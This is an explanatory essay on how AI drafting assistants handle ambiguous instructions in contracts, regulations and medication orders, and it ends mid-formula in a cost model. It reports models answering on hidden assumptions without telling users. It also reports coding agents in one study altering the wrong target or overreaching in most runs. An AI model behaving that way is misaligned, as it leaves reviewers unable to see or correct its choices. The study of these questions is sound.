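# Should AI drafting assistants resolve ambiguities silently or show them to users?

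## What makes a drafting instruction ambiguous, and what an assistant can do about it

A drafting assistant is an AI system that writes text for a person to check and adopt as a contract, regulation, medical order or similar document. The reviewer is the professional who checks and signs the draft. The assistant receives instructions in ordinary language, often in a single line, along with source material such as a statute, a patient's chart or a term sheet (a short summary of the main points of a deal). Both the instruction and the source can have more than one reasonable meaning, or reading. When the assistant finds two readings, it can pick one and continue, or present the choice to the reviewer. Which option serves the reviewer better depends a good deal on the kind of uncertainty and on who, if anyone, can resolve it.

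Three invented examples show the range.

Suppose a buyer's lawyer asks an assistant to draft a supply contract. The term sheet makes payment due "30 days after delivery", but the goods will arrive in four instalments over a year. The buyer may owe a quarter of the price 30 days after each instalment, or the whole price 30 days after the last one. A seller might even argue that the whole price is due 30 days after the first.

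An official asks for a regulation under a statute that sets standards for "new vehicles". Dealers import three-year-old cars and register them in the country for the first time, so those cars are new only to the register.

A clinician dictates "restart her metoprolol 50". Metoprolol, a heart and blood-pressure drug, comes in a slow-release form that patients take once a day and a quick-release form that they usually take twice a day. The patient's chart lists both, so the instruction could mean 50 milligrams once a day or twice a day, and the second would double the daily dose.

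### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing detail

A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct reasonable readings. American courts use much the same test for contracts, which is whether more than one meaning is reasonably consistent with the language (U.S. Department of Justice, *Ambiguities*, an entry in its archived manual on civil litigation). A vague text has one meaning with an unclear boundary. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) illustrate the difference with "harmful", which can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and "tall", which refers to a single property but no particular height. They add that one word can be both ambiguous and vague. The phrase "new vehicles" is both, since even after the official settles on "never previously owned", someone must still decide whether the dealer's demonstration car with 200 miles on it counts.

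An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out a detail the draft needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with three sisters who says he is going to visit "one of my sisters". The phrase doesn't specify which sister, though it has only one meaning. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a study of how AI systems answer incomplete questions, includes in its taxonomy expressions that lack a part readers expect. "Metoprolol 50" fits that description, since an order for this drug needs a form and a frequency as well as a number.

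Researchers on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) have not settled on one vocabulary. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, reserves "semantic ambiguity" for requests where each interpretation leads to a different but possibly complete answer, and "underspecification" for requests that nobody can fulfil without the missing fact. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) instead treats ambiguity as a property of the language itself, and underspecification as a property of the relation between a request and its context. Only the second account explains why the same four-word metoprolol order would be a perfectly good instruction for a patient with only one form on her chart.

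Here, "ambiguity" covers both phrases with two meanings and phrases that lack a detail, unless the difference matters, because the drafter faces the same practical decision in either case. Vagueness is treated separately because it is often best left alone. In *Ambiguity in Law*, the lexicographer Bryan Garner treats ambiguity as a disease of legal drafting but considers vagueness often useful, as in "prompt", "reasonable" and "substantial".

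All of this depends on the word "reasonable", which is itself vague. Garner describes a familiar pattern in which a trial court, an appeals court and the highest court each find a provision unambiguous, but each gives it a different meaning. He treats persistent disagreement among careful readers as evidence of ambiguity but not proof, since judges can be mistaken. An assistant, like a court, must first decide which readings are reasonable. If it counts every conceivable reading, it will find ambiguity in nearly every sentence, and if it counts only the most likely one, it will find none.

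### Where the uncertainty sits

An instruction can be ambiguous because the user left out information. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent, and selected cases where a researcher rephrased a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final question included information missing from the first. The missing information was most often scope, such as a period or a place (45% of those pairs), followed by precise terminology (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). These cases show that people often discover what they failed to specify only when they see the result. However, three people asking research questions are too few to support firm conclusions about lawyers or doctors, and a sample of rephrased questions cannot be used to estimate how often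 people leave things out.

Some gaps in an instruction are harder to notice in the result than others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of AI model and controlling software on versions of 48 computer tasks in which the goal, the background information or the constraints were ambiguous or absent. Unclear goals cut the rate of finished tasks by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2 points, but the rate at which agents stayed within the intended limits fell by 73. The scoring counted limits that nobody had disclosed to the agents, so this drop measures the effect of the missing information, not disobedience. Similarly, a contract looks unfinished without a price but can look complete without a restriction the client forgot to mention.

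The source document can also be ambiguous, sometimes without any particular phrase being at fault. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) examines technical standards that fix the format of messages between machines and describe in prose how to handle them. The format can permit a message for which the prose gives no clear response, even though every statement in the document is correct. Statutes can fail in the same way. A definition of "new vehicles" may work for cars from the factory and for used cars already on the domestic register, but leave it unclear whether a three-year-old import counts as new. To find this gap, an assistant has to think of cases like the import, because scanning the statute for suspicious words won't reveal it.

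The finished text can also be ambiguous, and other people will read it without the conversation that produced it. Lawyers distinguish a patent ambiguity, visible on the face of the document, from a latent one, which appears only when someone applies the words to the facts. The standard example, discussed at length in Silverstein's *Contract Interpretation and the Parol Evidence Rule* (2020), is an 1864 English case about cotton due to arrive on the *Peerless*, a name shared by two ships. Similarly, "30 days after delivery" is clear for one shipment but unclear for four, and a reader can spot the problem only from the delivery schedule. Silverstein distinguishes another kind of latent ambiguity, in which the parties use a word in a special sense. In one American case, the parties disputed whether "metallic pipes" included cast iron, and the dictionary definition and evidence of trade usage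 supported different answers.

Silverstein also notes that a court finds a contract ambiguous only if it can reasonably bear the meaning each party asserts. During drafting, nobody has asserted a meaning yet, so the drafter must guess which readings someone might later assert.

In ordinary talk, context clears up most of these difficulties. Solan (2018) observes in *The Interpretation of Legal Language* that for authoritative legal texts, it is unclear which context is relevant, or even legitimate. A lawyer's explanation to an assistant may therefore have little influence on how a contract is read once it is signed, and a pharmacist who receives the metoprolol order may never see the dictated sentence.

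An ambiguous instruction can therefore produce a clear draft. "The Buyer shall pay the full price 30 days after delivery of the final instalment" has only one reading. But if the parties agreed that the Buyer would pay by instalments, the sentence is wrong, and its clarity makes the error harder to notice.

### Looking up, asking, leaving open

Wen and colleagues argue that research agents should learn to distinguish uncertainty that more searching can resolve from information that only the user can supply. The same distinction applies to drafting, although an assistant may have to search before it knows which kind it has. With the clinician's order, if the pharmacy record shows that the patient stopped the twice-daily form in March, the assistant can resolve the ambiguity without raising it with the clinician, except perhaps in a note. If both forms are current, only the clinician knows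 which one was meant.

Asking the user has limits too. The buyer's lawyer may not know whether payment runs from each instalment, because the two businesses never discussed it. The lawyer then has to ask the client, and probably the seller. With the regulation, the official can tell the assistant which policy the department prefers, but that doesn't establish what the legislature meant or how much it left to the department.

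Some gaps hardly matter. *LHAW* runs agents on the incomplete task, observes how they behave and whether they end in different states, and labels each gap outcome-critical, divergent or benign. A drafter can try something similar by writing the clause under each reading and comparing the results. For example, if the supplier ships everything in one lorry, all three readings of the payment term produce the same due date.

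Some wording is left open on purpose. Writing about a European Union directive on environmental assessment, Anesa treats vagueness as an inherent feature of legislation that drafters can exploit to shape a text. Negotiators also use vague terms when a precise one would prevent a deal. An assistant that changes "prompt notice" to "notice within five days" has made a substantive change, even if the edit looks helpful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for the wider pattern in which an AI model fixes one meaning for a term that people would otherwise have argued over.

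### The assistant's options

An assistant that meets an ambiguity has six courses open to it. The payment clause shows how they differ.

| Option | What the buyer's lawyer receives |
|---|---|
| Silent resolution | A clause making the whole price due 30 days after the final instalment, with no comment |
| Stated assumption | The same clause, with a note that it assumes one payment after the final instalment |
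| Parallel alternatives | Two or three versions of the clause, one for each reading |
| Clarifying question | A question, before any clause: does each instalment start its own 30 days? |
| Abstention | The rest of the contract, with the payment clause blank until someone makes the choice |
| Keeping the open wording | "30 days after delivery", carried over on purpose, with a note that it does not settle the timing for instalments |

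Surfacing an ambiguity means telling the user that an instruction has more than one reading, whether by asking a question, flagging the ambiguity, stating an assumption or offering alternatives. Resolving it silently means acting on one reading without mentioning any others. The assistant may have noticed the other readings or missed them, and the user can't tell which. Both happen. Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but still answered such questions directly almost every time.

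Keeping the ambiguous wording creates a similar problem. Without the note, the user can't tell whether the assistant kept "30 days after delivery" deliberately or didn't notice the ambiguity, because the text is the same in both cases.

The right option also depends on the document. Open wording can suit a regulation, because the department may want to decide the used-import question later. It doesn't work in the metoprolol order, because the pharmacist has to dispense one form or the other. Parallel alternatives are convenient for a lawyer comparing clauses, but they are risky in a prescribing system, where two draft orders might both become active.

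### Two starting positions

One view is that the assistant should show the ambiguity to the user, because the choice is not the assistant's to make. Su and Cardie argue that a model that gives a single best guess has to make hidden assumptions about what the user intends, and that the resulting errors can spread into later decisions. In the payment clause, for example, whether the buyer pays in quarters or at the end determines which company finances the goods for most of a year, and a client would be surprised to learn that software had decided it. OpenAI similarly warns in the latest Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

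The opposing view starts from how common ambiguity is. Su and Cardie drew 1,000 general-knowledge questions at random from a standard collection. Its annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous, each with about four more specific questions it could mean. Contracts are longer than these questions, so they probably contain more ambiguities. An assistant that asked about every one would give the lawyer a list of questions instead of a draft, and people delegate drafting so that they don't have to make every small choice themselves. A competent junior colleague infers most of what a senior one leaves out and asks about the rest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who criticize hidden interpretation, concede that models must often choose one reading to be useful at all.

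Developers' guidance draws on both views. In its earlier Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 2026 announcement of the current version, puts more weight on good judgment in situations that instructions do not address, while still requiring faithfulness to what people intend. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) tells its model to infer what a user probably wants, to avoid assuming too much beyond that, and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. The two views differ on how likely or how serious a wrong reading must be before the assistant should raise the ambiguity, and none of these documents specifies that threshold.

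Each view also relies on a reviewer who reads carefully, which a known human weakness can undermine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and give too little weight to evidence against it, so a reviewer may miss an interpretation that the assistant chose silently. Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings, including correct ones, after seeing many that did not matter. A clinician may well dismiss a note about which metoprolol to restart after clicking past nine trivial notes that morning.

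## How assistants detect ambiguity, and what they do once they have

A language model can turn "30 days after delivery" into a finished payment clause without checking whether the phrase has more than one reading. To flag an ambiguity, an assistant needs a separate check or must have learned in training to notice ambiguities. Researchers have developed most of these checks on trivia questions and programming exercises, where someone can write down the right answer for each reading. Contracts and clinical orders don't come with such answers, so the checks' published error rates are only a rough guide to their accuracy in drafting.

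### Asking the model

The simplest check is to ask the model whether the instruction has more than one meaning, but the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) tested three small open models on sentences in which, for example, an engineer attaches an engine to a boxcar and sends "it" somewhere. "It" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they form. The models could sometimes name these candidates, but they struggled to identify the ambiguity unless the prompt pointed them towards it.

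When a prompt does ask models to look for ambiguity, they tend to flag clear text as well. Su and Cardie asked ten models to label their 1,000 general-knowledge questions as ambiguous or clear. Most models labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous questions correctly but did noticeably worse on the clear ones, calling many of them ambiguous. GPT-4 did the opposite, labelling about 90% of the clear questions correctly but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. A high detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model flags clear text.

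### Comparing several interpretations

Another approach ignores the model's opinion of the text and looks at what it does with it. The assistant carries out the same instruction several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and groups the results by meaning. If they fall into several groups, the instruction may have several readings. The usual measure of the spread is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

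Here $p_i$ is the share of results in group $i$. Suppose the assistant drafts the payment clause ten times. Six drafts make the whole price due after the final instalment, three make a quarter due after each instalment, and one makes the whole price due after the first. Then

$$H = -(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

Ten identical readings would give 0 bits, and an even split among three would give the maximum of 1.58. A developer might tell the assistant to flag anything above 0.5. The assistant would then not flag a nine-to-one split, which scores 0.47, even if the client wanted the reading in the one draft that differed.

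Methods differ in what they put into the groups. Semantic entropy, one of the comparison methods in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups answers that imply one another. Intent-Sim, which appears in a similar comparison in *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026), groups sampled guesses about what the user wants. This difference matters for drafting because all ten drafts might repeat the words "30 days after delivery". Grouped by wording, they would have zero entropy even though the contract would still be ambiguous. To detect the ambiguity, the assistant would have to compare something that follows from the wording, such as the payment dates for four deliveries.

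Entropy also doesn't separate ambiguous text from an unreliable model, since either can make sampled answers disagree, as Chen and colleagues point out. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much disagreement unreliability can cause. The researchers had models write code five times for the same requirement and counted the pairs of programs that behaved differently under test. On one set of tasks, ambiguous wording raised GPT-4's rate of conflicting pairs from 14% to 28%, which is a usable signal. When they pooled programs from several models on a harder set, the rate rose only from 51% to 57%, because the programs conflicted so often even when the requirement was clear. Disagreement among different models is therefore a weaker sign of ambiguity than it sounds, at least on difficult tasks.

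One remedy, input clarification ensembling, adds a step. The model first writes several clarified versions of the instruction and then answers each version several times. The part of the entropy that comes from ambiguity is the total minus the average that remains within each clarified version:

$$H_{\text{ambiguity}} = H_{\text{all answers}} - \overline{H}_{\text{within each version}}$$

The clinician's instruction "restart her metoprolol 50" could mean the slow-release or the quick-release form, so the model writes a version for each. If it always answers "once a day" to the first and "twice a day" to the second, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it comes from the instruction because none remains within either version. If the answers split evenly under both versions, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it remains within the versions and none of it comes from the instruction. In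 that case the model is unsure about the drug, and asking the clinician which form she meant would not help.

None of this works if the model always takes the same wrong reading. Its samples then agree perfectly.

### Changing the wording slightly

Chen and colleagues argue that having a model paraphrase an instruction, then checking whether its answers change, can hide the ambiguity the check is meant to find. The model has to interpret the instruction to paraphrase it, and the paraphrase may contain only that interpretation. A model that rewrites the metoprolol order as "resume metoprolol 50 mg once daily" has already chosen one reading of the order.

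Their alternative is to make small changes to the question without interpreting it. One version works on any model and uses fixed rules to swap a word for a common synonym, expand "who's" to "who is", replace "when" with "at what time", or put a neutral phrase such as "Given the information provided" in front of the question. The other version needs access to the model's internals. It ranks the words by their influence on the output, then masks, deletes or replaces the most influential ones. The model answers the original question five times and each altered question once. A second model judges which answers agree, and a single score summarizes how much the answers vary.

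Chen and colleagues tested the methods on two collections of text questions and two of questions about pictures. They report the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen ambiguous question a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, so that 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. These are the averages over the four collections, with a related vision model standing in for the first two models on the picture questions:

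| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Small changes by fixed rules | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Small changes guided by the model's internals | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The small changes do better than the alternatives, but ranking the pair correctly 64 times in 100 is still weak. The best single result was 0.79, on picture questions. On general-knowledge questions with a Wikipedia passage attached, the two versions scored between 0.50 and 0.63. All the models are small, and larger ones might do better.

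The method is also harder to apply to legal text because it assumes that swapping in a synonym doesn't change a sentence's possible readings. "Shipment" and "delivery" are near-synonyms in ordinary English, but in a sale of goods they can happen weeks apart. Swapping them would change the due date, so the scattered answers wouldn't show whether the original clause was ambiguous.

### Readings the model does not have

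Every method so far uses the model's own output, so it can reveal only readings that the model can produce. Tang and colleagues build this limit into their definition by distinguishing world ambiguity, which covers all the valid answers to a question, from model ambiguity, which covers only the valid answers a particular model can reach. Their example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. A model that has information about only one of the films can reach only one of these answers, so its output won't reveal the ambiguity.

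Their method, CircleClar, estimates which answers a model can reach:

1. Ask the model several times for every plausible answer, and pool the lists.
2. For each answer, have the model write a clarified question to which that answer would be correct.
3. Put the clarified question to the same model several times.
4. Keep the answer if it comes back most often and often enough to pass a threshold.

If no answer survives, the assistant abstains. If one survives it answers, and if two or more survive it asks the user.

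CircleClar recovered the set of reachable answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and data, but its advantage shrank as the models improved. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, it scored 49.3 out of 100 on a large set of general-knowledge questions, against 46.9 for a single request to list all plausible answers. On database queries, the single request did better, scoring 52.0 against 48.6. For a drafting assistant built on a strong model, asking the model for a list of readings is therefore a reasonable place to start.

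The rule for what to do next suits drafting less well. Under it, a model that can reach only one of several valid answers is right to give that answer. This makes sense for scoring a model on what it could have done, but in drafting it leaves the reviewer with a silent resolution that no check on the model could have caught. In the American dispute over whether "metallic pipes" included cast iron, an assistant without the trade meaning would produce only one reading and draft on it every time. More sampling won't supply the second reading, but a glossary of the trade, the parties' earlier contracts or a reviewer who knows the business might.

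Tang and colleagues also found that even the strongest model could reach far fewer answers, on average, than the annotators had listed, though the annotators' lists contained errors. A model can also return to the same false answer every time, and the cycle cannot distinguish this from knowledge.

### Flags on clear text

Models can also err badly in the other direction. Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite the requirement for each of 1,304 programming tasks in four ways, each containing one kind of ambiguity. People checked every rewrite for 328 of the tasks. In one rewritten task, the code must "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers, which could mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every number that appears more than once. The researchers then asked six models, released between March 2023 and January 2025, whether each requirement was ambiguous.

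Claude 3.5 caught nearly all the ambiguous requirements, often more than 96% of them, but precision, the share of flags that are correct, stayed around 50% for every model. A program that flagged everything would also score about 50%, because the design pairs each ambiguous requirement with its clear original. On one set, Claude 3.5 detected 97.6% of the ambiguous requirements with 49.7% precision, which implies that it flagged almost every clear one too. However, some of the "clear" requirements may have been ambiguous, because the researchers had removed worked examples from the requirements before rewriting them.

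The models were also poor at identifying what was ambiguous. On that same set, when a single word had two meanings, 70% of Claude 3.5's responses called the requirement ambiguous without identifying the word, 5.5% identified it and stopped there, and 22% offered interpretations or options. Yang and colleagues conclude that models rarely locate the ambiguity in more than 23% of responses, but their figure excludes responses that also offered interpretations. Those responses had presumably found the word too, which brings the total to about 28% here and 66% on an easier set. That is better than the reported figure, but still poor for a lawyer with a forty-page contract, who already expects it to contain an ambiguity and needs to know where.

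Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, report much higher scores for newer models. They wrote 30 business scenarios, each containing three of four types of ambiguity: missing context, imprecise definitions, conflicting information and imprecise language. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified 95.6% of the types, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92.2%, GPT-5.1 87.8% and DeepSeek 3.2 83.3%.

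The researchers gave each model definitions and examples of the four types of ambiguity and required it to name exactly three. Picking three at random would score 75% on average, and the lowest possible score was 67%. In effect, the task was to identify the one type that was absent. Gemini's 95.6% means it did this correctly in 26 of the 30 scenarios, and DeepSeek's 83.3% means it did so in 15. Every scenario contained ambiguity, so the study could not have detected false alarms.

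In its more useful breakdown by type, all four models did very well on vague definitions and on conflicts between stated goals. They diverged on imprecise language, such as "all new and underperforming channels", which could mean channels that are both new and underperforming or all channels that are either. Wording like this causes much of the trouble in contracts and statutes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.93 for imprecise language, Claude 0.80, GPT-5.1 0.72 and DeepSeek 0.59.

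### What false alarms do to a long document

Both studies used material in which ambiguity was at least as common as clarity. Most clauses in a competent draft are probably clear enough, so a flag there is more likely to be wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 clauses are ambiguous in a way that matters, and that a detector flags 70% of the ambiguous clauses (its sensitivity) and leaves 50% of the clear ones unflagged (its specificity). Those figures are close to what Su and Cardie measured for several models. The detector correctly flags 7 ambiguous clauses and misses 3, but it also flags 45 of the 90 clear clauses. The reviewer gets 52 flags, of which 7, or 13%, deserve attention.

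In general, if $b$ is the share of clauses that are ambiguous,

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times b}{\text{sensitivity} \times b + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - b)}$$

If half the clauses were ambiguous, as in a typical benchmark, 58% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A vendor could honestly report that figure even though its customers would see 13%.

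| Detector, on 100 clauses of which 10 are ambiguous | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sensitivity, 50% specificity | 7 | 45 | 13% |
| 100% sensitivity, 50% specificity | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| 70% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 7 | 9 | 44% |

Most of the flagged clauses are clear, so the list would improve a great deal if the detector stopped flagging clear clauses, but hardly at all if it merely caught every ambiguous one. The lack of a flag is also weak evidence that a clause is clear. Of the 48 clauses that the first detector leaves unflagged, 3 are ambiguous, so a reviewer who skips them has reduced the risk per clause only from 10% to about 6%.

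The 10% is an assumption, and the right figure will vary with the type of document and with what counts as reasonable. A developer can also combine checks, for instance by flagging a clause only when the assistant can state two readings and show that they lead to different outcomes. That would remove many false alarms, but it would miss ambiguities whose consequences the assistant fails to work out.

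### Answering anyway

Su and Cardie found that assistants seldom asked users clarifying questions, despite raising so many false alarms in the laboratory. After the labelling test, they asked the same ten models simply to answer the questions. Six of the models were from OpenAI (from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1), two were versions of Claude 3.5 and two were versions of Qwen 2.5. Su and Cardie used GPT-5 nano to record whether each response contained an answer, a clarifying question, a refusal or a combination of these.

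Typically, more than 95% of responses contained an answer, and refusals were rare. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than 5% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing".

Su and Cardie then repeated the test with relevant Wikipedia passages attached. Accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked even fewer clarifying questions. In the labelling test, the passages helped models recognize clear questions but not ambiguous ones, where accuracy stayed flat or fell. Su and Cardie think models treat a relevant passage as a cue that the question is answerable, whether or not it settles which question the user meant. Drafting assistants nearly always have a relevant passage, because someone has attached the statute, the chart or the term sheet. A term sheet full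 of detail about deliveries could likewise lead an assistant to treat the payment clause as clear when the payment timing is still unclear.

The labelling test also used a second model to sort the reasons models gave for calling a question ambiguous. Nearly all the models cited confusion between people or things with the same name more often than human annotators did, and cited scope less often. Scope was the most common omission in the research conversations described earlier, so the models seem to be checking partly for the wrong kinds of ambiguity.

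The labelling test may not show that models "know" when a question is ambiguous. A model that labels 70% of ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also half of the clear ones, distinguishes them only weakly, and some of its correct labels come from a general tendency to label questions ambiguous. The main test also told the models to answer directly, which does little to encourage clarifying questions. The models were also old, since even GPT-4.1 had been out for more than a year when the study appeared in May 2026, and several generations have followed.

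### Newer models and agents

Later tests give models more opportunity to ask questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming tasks. One of their examples is a request for "the square of A + B", which could mean $(A+B)^2$ or $A^2+B$. They told each model to ask one question at a time if it found an ambiguity, and otherwise to return code. Even so, the six models' performance fell sharply as the number of missing details rose. Models that spent more computation on reasoning wrote better code but were hardly any better at identifying what was missing.

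*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) provides contrary evidence on reasoning. Models that reason before replying, or were prompted to, asked more questions than earlier models without reasoning. But those models were mostly small, the main count ignored whether a question was relevant, and the model that asked most often was also by far the largest. It is still unsettled whether reasoning makes assistants ask when they should.

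Agents act on requests as well as answering them, so a wrong guess has immediate effects. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents routine maintenance tasks on simulated computer systems and varied how clearly the instruction identified the action, its target and its possible reach. A vague instruction might mention only "the old one" when several files fitted. The researchers turned off user approval for each action, but the agents could still stop and ask. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing, went further than necessary, or both in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted. Signs that a mistake would affect shared or live systems barely reduced the agents' willingness to act, though ideally an assistant that drafts drug orders would be more cautious when a mistake could do more harm.

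*AM-Bench*, which tests 20 combinations of model and control program, includes more recent models, such as GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4. Huang and colleagues recorded 20,160 runs and counted how often agents asked the user for information or permission. When the instructions were incomplete or ambiguous, agents under three of the four control programs asked in 8.5–10.7% of runs on average. Under the fourth, NullClaw, the same five models asked in 26.6%. Request rates varied more between control programs than between models, so a hospital or law firm buying an assistant cannot infer how often it will ask from which model it uses.

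Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For every run that contained a question, they substituted the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. On that estimate, answers would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the constraints were missing. If the tasks that prompted questions were of average difficulty, these gains imply that agents asked in about 30% of the runs without a goal and about 4% of the runs without constraints.

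The agents appear to ask when they are stuck. They can't proceed without a goal, but they do proceed when a constraint is missing. A drafting assistant that behaved the same way would ask for a missing price but not about a restriction the client forgot to mention.

### How often assistants ask in practice

The best deployment data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software vendor that summarized the study.

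These rates are much higher than Su and Cardie's, but they measure something broader. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Some of those choices probably also involved ambiguous requests, but the categories don't separate them. Anthropic adds that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the rate. Claude classified the sessions, and nearly all of the work was programming. Counting questions also leaves out the figure most useful to a reviewer, the number of requests where the agent should have asked but didn't.

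The gap is wider in ordinary chat. In logs from two chat services, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did, which left users to repair misunderstandings. In a comparison set of conversations between two people, one of whom played the assistant, both sides clarified at similarly low rates of 3% and 2%. A low rate therefore doesn't by itself show that an assistant is failing. The person playing the assistant may have guessed well, or the requests may have been clear.

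### Does training cause it?

Su and Cardie blame the way developers train assistants. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly have people rate or compare its responses, then adjust it to produce the kind that score well. Suppose one response to the payment instruction is a complete, well-phrased clause that makes the whole price due at the end, and another asks whether each instalment starts its own 30 days. The rater wants a clause and may not notice that the first response assumes one reading of the instruction, so they rate it higher. Over many such comparisons, the model learns to write the clause without raising the question. It may still be able to describe the ambiguity when someone asks, because the ratings never penalized that ability.

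This account is plausible and would explain why models can label ambiguity that they don't mention. But Su and Cardie argue for it without testing it. They did not compare a model before and after this stage of training, or change the reward and measure the effect.

Other evidence shows that training can change this behavior. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent, trained to clarify, that asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test. Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. But these examples don't show that training caused the silence in the first place, and at least two other causes could contribute. Models learn first from human writing and conversation, in which people seldom stop to clarify, so they may already tend not to ask before anyone rates their answers. The same five models also asked far more often under NullClaw than under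 the other control programs, and their training can't explain that difference. Instructions and software account for some of the silence, and the buyer of a drafting assistant may be able to change both.

To separate these causes, a researcher could give one model the same ambiguous instructions at successive stages of its training, keeping the prompt and software constant. If clarifying questions disappeared only after the stage that uses human ratings, Su and Cardie's explanation would be much stronger. If they were already rare before that stage, the ratings would at most have preserved a habit the model learned from people.

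## When a question or a flag is worth its cost

Asking users about every ambiguity would be no better than asking as rarely as assistants do now. The assistant, or the company that configures it, needs a way to compare the burden of raising an ambiguity with the harm of guessing wrong.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) worked out such a comparison for LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut read each email a user opened and estimated the chance that the user wanted an appointment. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar with the appointment filled in.

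Several of Horvitz's twelve principles apply to drafting. A system should consider how uncertain it is about what the user wants and ask about the uncertainties that matter, while weighing the risk of bothering the user needlessly. It should make poor guesses easy to reject. It should also do less when it is unsure. For example, if LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

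To choose among the three actions, Horvitz compares their expected utilities. If $q$ is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility of creating one is

$$EU(\text{act}) = q \cdot u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-q) \cdot u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

and the formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wanted appointment is worth 1 if LookOut simply creates it, 0.9 if it asks first and 0.4 if it does nothing. When the user wants no appointment, doing nothing is worth 1, asking 0.8 and acting 0.2. LookOut should then do nothing when $q$ is below about 29%, act when it is above about 86%, and ask in between.

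These thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so LookOut's threshold for opening one should be higher. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse and the threshold falls. LookOut also let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

When LookOut opens a calendar the user doesn't want, the user sees it and closes it. A wrong reading of "30 days after delivery" is harder to notice because the clause around it looks finished. The harm it does depends heavily on whether the reviewer catches it before signing, so any estimate of that harm has to account for the review.

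### The cost of one ambiguity

Suppose an assistant has found an ambiguity and prefers one reading. The model below uses seven quantities, all with illustrative values. The costs can be in any shared unit, such as minutes of a lawyer's time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Chance that the preferred reading is right | 0.9 |
| $L$ | Loss if someone signs a draft with the wrong reading | varies |
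| $k$ | Cost of correcting a wrong reading during review | varies |
| $r_0$ | Chance that the reviewer catches a wrong reading without a flag | 0.3 |
| $r_1$ | Chance that the reviewer catches it with a flag | 0.8 |
| $f$ | Cost of a flag, mostly the time to read it | 1 |
| $a$ | Cost of a question that settles the matter | 15 |

If the assistant resolves the ambiguity silently, the reading is wrong with probability $1-p$. The reviewer then either misses the error, at a cost of $L$, or catches it, at a cost of $k$:

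$$C_{\text{silent}} = (1-p)\left[(1-r_0)L + r_0 k\right]$$

A flag costs $f$ every time but improves the reviewer's chances:

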